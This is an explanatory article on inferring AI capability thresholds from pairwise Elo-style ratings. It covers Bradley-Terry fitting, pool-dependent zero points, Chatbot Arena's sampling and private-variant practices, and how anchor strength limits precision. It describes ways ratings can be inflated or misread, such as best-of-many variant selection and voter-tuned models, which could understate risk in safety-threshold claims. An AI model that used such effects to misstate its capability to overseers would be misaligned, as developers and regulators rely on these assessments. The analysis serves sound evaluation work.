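# Reliability of capability thresholds inferred from pairwise rankings of AI models

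## From pairwise comparisons to a claim about a threshold

A pairwise ranking of AI models orders them by the results of comparisons between two models at a time. In each comparison, two models answer the same prompt or play against each other, and a judge declares a win, a loss or a tie. A statistical procedure then uses all the results to give each model a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. Most people use these ratings to see how models rank against each other. Several AI companies have also written safety policies around capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a different decision. A rating that rises with each new model seems like a way to tell when a model has reached such a threshold.

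### Comparisons and their judges

The best-known source of human verdicts is Chatbot Arena, a website run by the company Arena. Visitors type any prompt they like, read two models' answers side by side and vote for the better one by their own standards. Collecting enough votes for every new model takes time and money, so many benchmarks use another AI model as the judge instead.

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) used an AI judge that graded both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria (adherence, helpfulness, factuality, completeness, clarity and fluency). The average difference between the grades decided the winner. AI judges tend to favour the answer they read first, so Kargi and Salinas ran every comparison in both orders and recorded a tie when the verdict flipped. Swapping the order does not correct AI judges' preference for long answers or for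 answers that resemble their own.

The choice of judge can greatly change a model's results. Arena-Hard is a benchmark that compares every model with one fixed baseline model. Kargi and Salinas report that Google's Gemini-2.5 won 79.0% of its comparisons there under one judge and 49.1% under another, and fell from second place to eighth. The published margins of error, 2 and 2.5 percentage points, covered sampling error but not the effect of the judge, which was more than ten times as large.

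When two models play chess or bargain over a fixed sum, the final position or the payoff determines who won. The result doesn't depend on a judge's taste, so a model gains nothing from a long-winded style. But chess results are mainly evidence about how well a model plays chess.

### The Bradley-Terry model and Elo points

Whatever the judge, the usual way from verdicts to ratings is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the chance that model i beats model j as

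P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Ri − Rj)/400))

where Ri and Rj are the two ratings in Elo points, the unit familiar from chess. The odds of a win are then 10^((Ri − Rj)/400), so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The formula can also convert win rates back into points. Gemini-2.5's two results on Arena-Hard put it about 230 points above the baseline model under one judge and about 6 points below it under the other.

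The formula uses only the difference between two models' ratings, so adding 500 points to every model changes no prediction, and the scale has no natural zero. The formula also assumes that these differences add up along a chain, which is an empirical assumption. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, then A is rated 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared. Ratings are useful because they allow such predictions, but the predictions can be wrong, since C might have a strength that helps it against A and not against B.

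The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 for experiments in which people compare items two at a time. They gave each item i a positive strength πi and wrote the chance that i beats j as πi/(πi + πj). Substituting πi = 10^(Ri/400) gives the expression above.

To fit the model, a leaderboard's operators look for the set of ratings that makes the observed results most probable. Statistical software usually works with strengths θ on a natural logarithmic scale, where the chance of a win is σ(θi − θj) and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Each comparison gets a label y, which is 1 if i won, 0 if j won and 0.5 for a tie, and contributes

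y log σ(θi − θj) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(θi − θj))

to a total. The software adjusts all the strengths together until the total is as large as possible. In practice the operators often subtract a small penalty for extreme strengths, because, as Arena explains, a small sample may otherwise leave the solution undetermined.

The last step converts the strength θ into a rating R in Elo points. Kargi and Salinas use R = 1500 + (400/ln 10)θ, which makes one unit of θ equal to about 174 points. Arena says it multiplies by 400 and adds 1000, and calls this conversion purely cosmetic. The conversion doesn't affect the predictions, but a reader needs to know the multiplier to turn points back into win rates. Multiplying strengths in natural-log units by 400, for example, would make a 400-point lead mean odds of about 2.7 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

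### The running Elo update

Elo points take their name from Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess player whose rating system the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960. His method handles games one at a time. After each game a player's rating moves by

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

where S is the result (1, 0.5 or 0), E is the result that the two ratings predicted, and K sets the size of the step. Take K = 32. A player rated 1000 who beats a player rated 1200 had an expected result of 0.24, and gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points. Had the same player beaten someone rated 800, the gain would have been about 8.

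The update and the Bradley-Terry fit assume the same relationship between strength and the probability of winning. S − E is the slope of the fit's objective for a single game, so each update is a small step towards the fitted solution. But the two methods give different answers on the same data. Suppose A and B both start at 1000, A wins the first game and B wins the second. After the first game, A rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. A then loses as the slight favourite and ends at about 998.5, with B at about 1001.5. If the order of the games is reversed, A finishes ahead. The Bradley-Terry fit uses both games at once and rates A and B as equal in either case.

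This sensitivity to recent games is useful for rating chess players, because people improve and decline. Arena calls it both the benefit and the drawback of the running method, because the score adapts when conditions change but never converges. The argument for giving recent games more weight is much weaker for a released AI model, because its weights are fixed and it does not improve or decline. According to Kargi and Salinas, leaderboards based on human votes now usually fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the results together and report the outcome in Elo points. An "Elo score" on such a leaderboard is therefore typically not calculated with Elo's update.

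### Capability thresholds in the companies' frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. They accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) distinguish capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, from compute thresholds, which concern the computing resources it needs, and risk thresholds, which concern the likelihood and impact of harm. They regard capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. It has still been a popular one, partly because estimates of the risk of rare catastrophes vary widely.

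Twelve companies have since published frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded them against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recommend rules under which, if a measurable indicator of risk reaches a stated level (the threshold), the safeguards must reach a corresponding level. The published frameworks are mostly vaguer. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but the vague wording leaves it unclear what would count as a violation.

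Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, 2026, sets a first threshold for chemical and biological weapons at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and deploy weapons with serious catastrophic potential. A higher threshold covers novel weapons and is met if the model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" now needed for them. Anthropic takes this to mean that a well-resourced team could do with the model what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. The comparison could be, for example, with a team that has only the best AI models of 2023.

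OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. "High" capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and "Critical" capability could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI first applied the Critical level in September 2026, to its model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing it at every stage. These definitions may change. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reached its second version in April 2025, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that another rewrite was under way.

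*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning behind Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which addresses the misuse of models. The company defines "capability thresholds at which misuse could occur" and maps each one to a measurable score on a set of test tasks, which stand in for what a malicious user would need the model to do. If a model falls well below that score, the developer can argue that it lacks the ability to cause the harm and needs no special safeguards.

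All of these definitions concern what someone could accomplish with the model or what the model could accomplish by itself. Any comparison they include is with a human specialist or the technology of some past year. None refers to the model's rank among its contemporaries. A mediocre model might therefore exceed every threshold even if the strongest model in an earlier, weaker field met none of them.

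Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to being a point on a scale. It is met if the company's models replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities to double, with automated research plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in "effective" scale, from three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, then doubling the rate means fitting two years' progress into one, or something like an 81-fold gain.

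Even with a number in the definition, the parties could not tell by inspection whether the threshold had been met. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. On November 10 Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current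 models. With an estimate of 1.97 and a threshold of 2, the conclusion depends on the size of the error, and a better definition of the threshold would not have helped.

### The attraction of ratings

Developers have reason to look for a better way to test whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but it conceded that ruling the threshold out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. OpenAI's framework sets two levels but does not describe the tests in detail, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

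A test with a fixed set of items also becomes less useful for comparing models once they answer nearly all of the items correctly. On 100 questions, the score of a model that answers 98% correctly has a standard error (the typical size of the error that comes from a limited sample) of about 1.4 percentage points. Scores of 98% and 99% are therefore indistinguishable, although one model might be considerably better than the other at harder tasks. Examiners can write a harder test, but its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

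Pairwise comparisons can still separate two models that are both too good for a fixed test. If one beats the other in 64% of comparisons, the fit gives a gap of 100 points. The available opponents improve with the field, so the ratings seem to continue upwards along a single scale. AI judges also make the comparisons easier to collect. There is political demand, too, for one scale that all developers could share. Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) that on November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. For the common benchmarks, it suggested a mix of evaluations, including perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. Perplexity is not a pairwise rating, but leaderboards already publish pairwise ratings, which may appeal to anyone who wants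 an agreed number for general capability.

### The inference in six premises

Suppose a developer sets a cutoff of 1500 Elo points and a new model, the target model, scores 1560. The developer concludes that the target model has crossed the capability threshold. This argument requires the following premises.

1. **Ratings stay comparable when the pool changes.** The pool is the set of all models whose comparisons go into one fit. A rating of 1500 has to stand for the same strength now as it did when the developer drew the line, although models have joined and left in the meantime.
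2. **The references and the sample locate the target precisely enough.** Reference opponents are models of known or assumed rating against which the new model competes. They have to be suitable for measuring a model of its strength, and there have to be enough comparisons.
3. **One number describes strength against all opponents.** The target's results have to follow from its overall strength and not from the particular models it happened to meet.
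4. **Winning comparisons tracks the capability in question.** If the threshold concerns biological weapons, then whatever makes a judge prefer one answer to another has to rise and fall with the ability to help somebody build one.
5. **The threshold has a known place on the scale.** Somebody has to have shown that the dangerous ability begins at 1500, for instance by rating models already known to have it or to lack it.
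6. **The estimate lies beyond the threshold by more than the total error.** The 60 points between 1500 and 1560 have to exceed the uncertainty from all sources together, including the uncertainty about where the line belongs.

The 60-point lead in this example is a smaller margin than it may look. It corresponds to winning 59 out of 100 comparisons against a model exactly at the threshold, while two evenly matched models would each win 50.

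The fourth and fifth premises connect a model's standing among other models to what people could do with it. More votes cannot establish these premises, and they aren't needed if the only question is which chatbot people prefer. A claim about a threshold requires all six premises to be true. If each had a 90% chance of being true, and the chances were independent, all six would hold only 53% of the time. They are unlikely to be independent, since a badly chosen set of opponents can undermine several at once, but the calculation shows why moderate confidence in each premise does not justify moderate confidence in the conclusion.

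A developer may also want to argue that a model falls below the threshold, as in Google DeepMind's case for a model that lacks a dangerous ability. The first five premises stay the same, but the sixth now requires the estimate to be below the threshold by more than the total error. Understating the error is more dangerous in this case, because it can lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs.

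## Why a rating has meaning only within its pool of models

The first premise of a threshold claim is that a rating of 1500 keeps its meaning when the pool of models changes. The Bradley-Terry model does not guarantee this, because it uses only the differences between ratings. Ratings of 1600, 1500 and 1400 fit any set of comparisons as well as ratings of 2600, 2500 and 2400. More comparisons cannot distinguish between them, so the operators have to choose the zero by convention.

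### Conventions for the zero

In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) had 18 models fight 918 duels in which each model writes programming puzzles for the other to solve. They set the scale by fixing the alphabetically first model, Claude Haiku 4.5, at 1000. On that scale, GPT-5.4 is rated 1746 and GPT-4o is rated 135. If they had fixed GPT-4o at 1000 instead, GPT-5.4 would be rated 2611 and Haiku 1865, and every prediction would be the same. If they applied their rule to a larger pool, a new model whose name began with "a" would be fixed at 1000, and all the other ratings would shift.

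Their results also give Haiku a margin of error of exactly zero because its rating is fixed. Haiku's strength relative to the other models is still uncertain, but that uncertainty appears in the other models' margins.

Another convention fixes the pool's mean rating at a round number such as 1000 or 1500. Operators can adopt it unintentionally, because many of them subtract a penalty for extreme strengths when they fit the rating model. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared strengths θ. Adding the same constant to every strength doesn't change how well the solution fits the results, so the penalty alone determines the constant, and it is smallest when the strengths average zero. (Treating the penalty as a prior belief gives the same result.) The conversion that Kargi and Salinas use puts a strength of zero at 1500, so such a fit would have a mean rating of 1500 whichever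 models were in the pool.

### When a new model joins

Suppose models A, B and C have ratings of 1600, 1500 and 1400, and the operators keep the mean rating at 1500. A developer has set a threshold at 1600 and announces that A has reached it. Then model D joins, and its results place it 200 points above A. The four ratings would be 1800, 1600, 1500 and 1400, with a mean of 1575, so the operators subtract 75 points from each.

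| Model | Before D joins | After, with the mean held at 1500 | After, with B held at 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1600 | 1525 | 1600 |
| B | 1500 | 1425 | 1500 |
| C | 1400 | 1325 | 1400 |
| D | not in the pool | 1725 | 1800 |

A is now rated 1525, so it no longer reaches 1600, even though its weights are the same and it still beats B 64% of the time. A weak newcomer has the opposite effect. If a model 200 points below C had joined instead of D, every rating would have risen by 75 points and A would be rated 1675. A model slightly below the threshold could therefore cross it without improving.

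As AI advances, most new models are stronger than the pool's average. If the mean rating is fixed at 1500, a threshold of 1600 always lies 100 points above that average, so a model needs more ability to reach it each year. This upward drift is dangerous for a safety policy because a model that would have triggered stronger safeguards one year might not trigger them the next.

Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues (2026), in *ArtifactArena*, describe this rising standard as an advantage. In their benchmark, models design robots that try to push each other off a platform in a physics simulation. The simulator and the rules stay the same, but stronger robots keep joining as opponents, so the benchmark never becomes too easy and remains useful for ranking the newest models. But if the operators held the mean rating fixed, the rating of the best robot designed by GPT-6 Astra, which was 1539 in October 2026,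 would fall as stronger robots joined, even though the robot's design stayed the same.

A fixed anchor prevents the shift. If the operators hold B at 1500, A stays at 1600 when D joins, as the last column of the table shows. The developer can then state the threshold as "100 points above B". The estimated gap between A and B may still move a little, because D's results against both models provide new evidence about it. Unlike the 75-point shift, this movement is sampling error and shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

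The anchor has to be a frozen version of a model that remains available for new comparisons. If a company quietly updates the model under the same name, every other rating shifts too. Even with a fixed anchor, only outside reference points can establish what people could do with a model of B's strength.

### Percentage gaps between ratings

Because the zero is arbitrary, a percentage difference between two ratings is meaningless, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), nevertheless gives one. In March 2026, the best American model on Arena's leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6, was rated 1503 and the best Chinese model 1464, a lead the report gives as "39 points (2.7%)". The same lead would be 8.4% if Arena subtracted 1000 from all its ratings, and 1.6% if it added 1000.

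The report also gives two percentages for the same gap. Opus 4.6 led GLM-5, the best model with publicly downloadable weights, by 49 points. The main text gives this lead as 3.4%, the result of dividing by the lower rating, and the chapter's highlights give it as 3.3%, the result of dividing by the higher one. Percentages also distort comparisons over time. In May 2023 the corresponding lead was 174 points, or 15.2%, over a model rated about 1148. The same 174 points over GLM-5, rated 1454, would be only 12.0%, so part of any apparent narrowing comes from the general rise in ratings.

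The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two ratings into a win rate. On the usual scale, a lead of 39 points means winning about 56% of comparisons, and a lead of 174 points means winning about 73%.

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of the 2025 edition, had already put the gap between the first and tenth models on the leaderboard at 5.4%, down from 11.9% a year earlier. Journalists then compared such figures with actual percentages. The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap between American and Chinese models had "collapsed to 2.7%" from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in 2023. The 2023 figures are differences in scores on ordinary tests, where zero means that a model got nothing right. According to the 2025 edition, the gaps on those same tests had already fallen to between 0.3 and 8.1 points by the end of 2024. The Chinese models had caught up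 a great deal, but the 2.7% doesn't measure how much.

Even the ratings for a given month can change between editions of the AI Index. According to The Decoder's *AI Index 2025 documents continued growth in AI capabilities and adoption*, the 2025 edition put the best American model of February 2025 at 1385 and the best Chinese model at 1362. For the same month, the 2026 edition gives 1405 and 1400. The gap shrank from 23 points to 5, so a shift in the scale's zero point cannot fully explain the change. The 2026 figures come from a leaderboard with "style control", which adjusts for features such as answer length, and that may account for some of the change. If a developer had set a threshold at 1400, the best Chinese model of that month would have missed it in the 2025 edition and reached it in the 2026 edition.

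### Connected and disconnected pools

Fixing one anchor sets the zero point for the whole pool only if the comparisons link all the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) applies a condition that Lester Ford published in 1957. For every way of splitting the pool into two groups, each group must contain a model that has beaten a model in the other group. Otherwise the Bradley-Terry fit has no unique, finite solution. A tie between models in different groups is enough for that split, because it counts as half a win for each model.

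Suppose A has beaten B in 640 of 1,000 comparisons and C has beaten D in 640 of 1,000, but neither A nor B has been compared with C or D. The fit puts A 100 points above B and C 100 points above D, but it doesn't determine the distance between the two pairs. The operators could raise both A and B by 500 points without making the observed results any less probable.

Now suppose B meets C once and wins. Raising the ratings of A and B further above those of C and D always makes the results more probable, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. The best-fitting gap is finite only if C or D has also won a comparison against A or B.

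Software that subtracts a penalty for extreme strengths will print finite ratings in all these cases, which hides the problem. With no comparisons between the pairs, the penalty pulls each pair's average strength to zero. On a scale centred on 1500, A and C would then both appear at 1550 and B and D at 1450, even if C and D were far weaker than A and B. A reader could not tell from the leaderboard that A and C are tied because of the penalty and not because of any result.

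Two groups of models that are rarely compared with each other can satisfy Ford's condition, but the rating gap between them remains very uncertain. If B and C have been compared ten times and each has won five, the best estimate of their gap is zero, with a standard error of about 110 points. Thousands more comparisons between A and B, or between C and D, would not reduce that error. An anchor in one group therefore does little to help locate a target model in the other.

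Singh and colleagues show the effect in a simulation with seven models whose true ratings run from 1000 to 1450. They drew 2,000 comparisons twice, first pairing every model with every other and then restricting which models could be paired, and fitted ratings to each set with Arena's published code. The first set recovered the true order of all seven models, while the second put four in the wrong places. Some patterns of pairings can therefore make a ranking wrong, but Singh and colleagues claim only that Arena's pool could become disconnected, not that it has.

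### Unequal sampling and retired models on Chatbot Arena

Their main concern is how Arena's operators ran the leaderboard. They assembled records of about two million comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The records include votes Arena had released, the leaderboard's history, data from Cohere's own models, and 5,800 comparisons they collected from the site in early 2025. Several of them work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seldom appeared.

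"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports large differences in how often models appeared in Chatbot Arena comparisons. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all comparisons, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Over the whole period, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operators of Arena, then called LMArena, objected to some of the figures in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They put the share of open models at 40.9% and complained that the paper's figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose licences are restrictive. Little of this disagreement remains, because the revised paper gives 29.7% for models with public weights and another 8.9% for fully open-source models, or 38.6% together. The operators also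 said that they deliberately show the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

Unequal sampling alone doesn't push a rating up or down if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, because the fit accounts for which opponents a model met. It does make the ratings of rarely shown models less precise. It also gives some companies more data to train on, since a provider that serves its own model sees every prompt that visitors send to it. To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. Against a fixed opponent on the Arena-Hard benchmark, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons. The difference between the first and the last corresponds to about 200 Elo points. The gain did not carry over to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the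 versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

LMArena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and doesn't represent votes on the live site. That is a fair objection to the exact size of the effect, but prompts also recur on the live site, where 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month.

Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that had almost stopped appearing without any announcement. Retirement does harm mainly when the kinds of questions visitors ask change, as they have on Arena. The share of prompts in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model's results therefore come from an older mixture of prompts than the one newer models compete on.

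In another simulation, Singh and colleagues compared four models on two kinds of task, the first more common early on and the second more common later. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. On an equal mix of the two, B would win 55% of comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of 35 rating points. If D were retired after meeting B only on the first kind of task, the fitted ratings would put B about 380 points ahead. Retiring D halfway through the simulation also changed the order of the remaining models, with A finishing lower and B and C higher than when all four took part throughout.

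The simulation uses win rates chosen to make the effect visible, so it doesn't measure how far Arena's own ratings have moved. It does show that a fixed anchor isn't enough to keep ratings comparable. If the anchor retires and the prompts change, "100 points above B" no longer means what it did, even though B's weights are the same.

One remedy is to keep the retired models' work. In ArtifactArena the robots are files, so a new robot can compete against older models' best designs without anyone running those models again. A benchmark with a fixed set of prompts could likewise store its anchor's answers, but this doesn't work for a site where visitors write their own prompts, because there would be no stored answers to new prompts.

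### Private variants

Arena let providers test several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels and publish a score for only one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. They identified the makers by asking the anonymous models who had built them, so some attributions may be wrong.

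When a provider picks the variant with the highest measured rating, it selects for luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1200 and found that the best of 20 rated about 50 points higher. A summary box in the same paper still gives an older, larger figure of about 100 points for 10 variants. LMArena objected that the original simulation had simply drawn numbers from a bell curve of arbitrary width. LMArena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that LMArena had simulated identical submissions.

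The two estimates largely measure different things. A rating based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 identical models would therefore be rated about 14 points too high on average, which is close to the operators' figure. For the highest-rated of 20 variants to gain 50 points, the measured ratings need a standard deviation of about 27 points. Luck alone would produce that spread only with about 170 votes per variant. With thousands of votes each, most of the gain would have to come from real differences in how often voters prefer one variant to another.

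Singh and colleagues also tested this on the live site by entering the same Cohere model twice under different labels. The two entries received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlap. Both sides are right, because the gap is ordinary noise and a provider allowed to publish only the higher score can benefit from it. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

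The operators argue that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping providers find their best model is good. That is reasonable for someone choosing a chatbot, but less reassuring for a threshold claim, because the variant that voters like best may not be the most capable or the one that people end up using. For example, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard that it had customised to appeal to human voters. Arena later added the publicly released version as a separate entry and said, in a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

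### The rules since then

The operators have made some of the changes they promised. According to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena has kept a public list of retired models since June 15, 2025. Under the version updated on April 30, 2026, publicly available models typically have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments. At least 20% of comparisons must be between two such models, which helps keep the public part of the pool connected.

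If Arena tested a model before release, it also now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. If the fit pools old and new votes, the bias from luck in the old votes shrinks only gradually. With 3,000 votes from testing and 2,000 since release, 60% of the original bias would remain.

Providers still choose among variants. Willison complained that the operators' first response skipped this issue, which he found the most interesting in the paper. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score and suggested a limit of perhaps three variants at a time. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allow several variants, subject to the system's capacity. Arena shares the results privately with the provider and then removes the model, and the provider may withdraw a variant before testing is complete. An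 outsider who sees a new model rated 1560 therefore cannot tell whether it was the only candidate or the best of twenty, and cannot correct for the selection without knowing how many variants were tested.

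## How the strength of the reference opponents limits what a rating shows

The second premise of a threshold claim is that the comparisons locate the target model precisely enough on the scale. This precision depends on both the number of comparisons and the strength of the reference opponents. If a new model beats a very weak one every time, the results show that it is much stronger but not how much stronger. The Bradley-Terry model can be used to calculate how much each comparison adds to the precision.

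### The information in one comparison

Let d be the target's lead over a reference opponent in natural-log units (one unit is about 174 Elo points), and let p = σ(d) be its chance of winning. As d changes, the contribution of a comparison with result y to the total that the fit maximises has

slope = y − p

curvature = −p(1 − p)

The curvature is the same whether the target wins or loses. Its size, p(1 − p), is the Fisher information in one comparison, and information from separate comparisons adds up. When the total is large, the fit worsens quickly as d moves away from its best value, so only a narrow range of leads is plausible. The standard error of the estimated lead is inversely proportional to the square root of the total information.

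| Target's lead in Elo points | Chance of winning | Information, p(1 − p) | Comparisons that match 100 against an equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 200 | 76% | 0.183 | 137 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.083 | about 300 |
| 600 | 97% | 0.030 | about 840 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.010 | about 2,550 |

An opponent rated 200 points above or below the target is nearly as useful as one with the same rating. With a 400-point gap, the same precision takes three times as many comparisons as against an equally rated opponent, and with an 800-point gap it takes about 25 times as many.

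When a model improves by 100 rating points, its win rate against an opponent it used to equal rises from 50% to 64%, or 14 more wins per hundred comparisons. Against an opponent that was already 800 points weaker, its win rate rises only from 99.0% to 99.4%, or one more win in about 230 comparisons.

Gaps this large occur in Henniger and Poesia's puzzle duels, where GPT-5.4 is rated 1,611 points above GPT-4o. According to the formula, about 2,700 duels between those two would provide as much information as one duel between equally rated models.

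*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) reports that the information a pool's comparisons give about ratings depends on both which competitors meet and how far apart they are in strength. A fully connected pool may therefore still give only an imprecise rating for a model far stronger than all the others.

### Twenty wins out of twenty

Suppose a new model meets one reference opponent 20 times and wins every time. If its chance of winning each time is p, this result has probability p²⁰, which is highest when p = 1. The best-fitting lead is therefore infinite, as it is for any one-sided record. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes two remedies: a penalty for extreme strengths, and a Bayesian prior, which is a starting assumption about how strong competitors are likely to be.

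Both remedies give a finite rating, but its value depends heavily on the remedy. If the operators add one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the record, the odds become 21 to 1 and the lead is 529 points. If they instead add half a win and half a loss to the same record, the odds become 41 to 1 and the lead is 645 points, which is 116 points more.

The 20 wins let the developer say, with one-sided 95% confidence, that the model is at least about 317 points ahead. Setting p²⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.861, the win probability at that lead, and with any smaller lead a run of 20 wins would happen less than 5% of the time. The wins set no upper bound, because a larger lead makes such a run more likely. A model 400 points ahead would win all 20 comparisons 15% of the time, and one 800 points ahead would do so 82% of the time.

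A developer can claim that a model has crossed a threshold 300 points above the reference after 20 straight wins. The claim takes 32 straight wins if the threshold is 400 points above the reference, and 302 if it is 800 points above. But no winning streak can show that a model is *below* a threshold, because the streak is compatible with an arbitrarily large lead. A developer who wants to release a model without stronger safeguards therefore needs a reference that beats it at least some of the time. Such references are hardest to find for the newest and strongest models.

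### Twenty-two anchors on Arena-Hard

Many benchmarks use a single anchor to save money. Comparing 22 models with each other involves 231 pairs, while using one of them as the anchor for the rest involves 21. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of anchor matters.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used version 2.0 of Arena-Hard, which has 750 items: 500 difficult questions from real users, on subjects such as software engineering and mathematics, and 250 creative writing tasks. For each item, an AI judge compared the answers of every pair among 22 models and gave one of five verdicts, from a clear loss to a clear win. They did this with five judges, each of which gave 173,250 verdicts, for a total of 866,250.

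They first ranked the models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to one judge's verdicts on all the pairs. Then they ranked the models again using only the comparisons with one anchor, and repeated this for each of the 22 possible anchors. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

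With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Google's Gemma 3 27B, a model from the middle of the pool. It gave a tau of 0.957, with 5 of the 231 pairs in the wrong order. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the pool, which gave a tau of 0.818, with 21 pairs in the wrong order. Don-Yehiya and colleagues plotted each anchor's quality against its rank and found an inverted U, with the worst anchors at the top and bottom of the ranking.

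The evidence is strongest for anchors at the top of the ranking. Under all five judges, o3 was the worst of the 22 anchors. The largest error came with GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, when using o3 as the anchor put 39 pairs in the wrong order. Results for weak anchors are less consistent. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was the second-worst anchor under DeepSeek-V3 (0.827) but better than average under GPT-OSS 120B (0.922), though a model's place in the ranking also changes from judge to judge.

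On a second benchmark, AlpacaEval, with 11 models and 805 items, a weak anchor distorted the ranking most. Using the old and weak Falcon 40B as the anchor gave a tau of 0.600, with 11 of 55 pairs in the wrong order. Using either of two mid-strength models, Mixtral 8x22B or Qwen2 72B, put only one pair in the wrong order.

### Items that cannot separate two models

o3 is a poor anchor because it wins too often. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 items. If two models both lose to the anchor on an item, that item gives no reason to rank one above the other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call an item informative for two models if the models get different verdicts against the anchor.

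Suppose two models of similar strength are compared with the same reference opponent, the anchor, and the judge can only name a winner. An item helps distinguish the two models only if one beats the anchor and the other loses to it. If each model has a chance p of beating the anchor and the results are independent, the probability of this is 2p(1 − p). Half of the items are therefore informative when the anchor is as strong as the models, about 17% when it is 400 rating points away, and about 2% when it is 800 points away.

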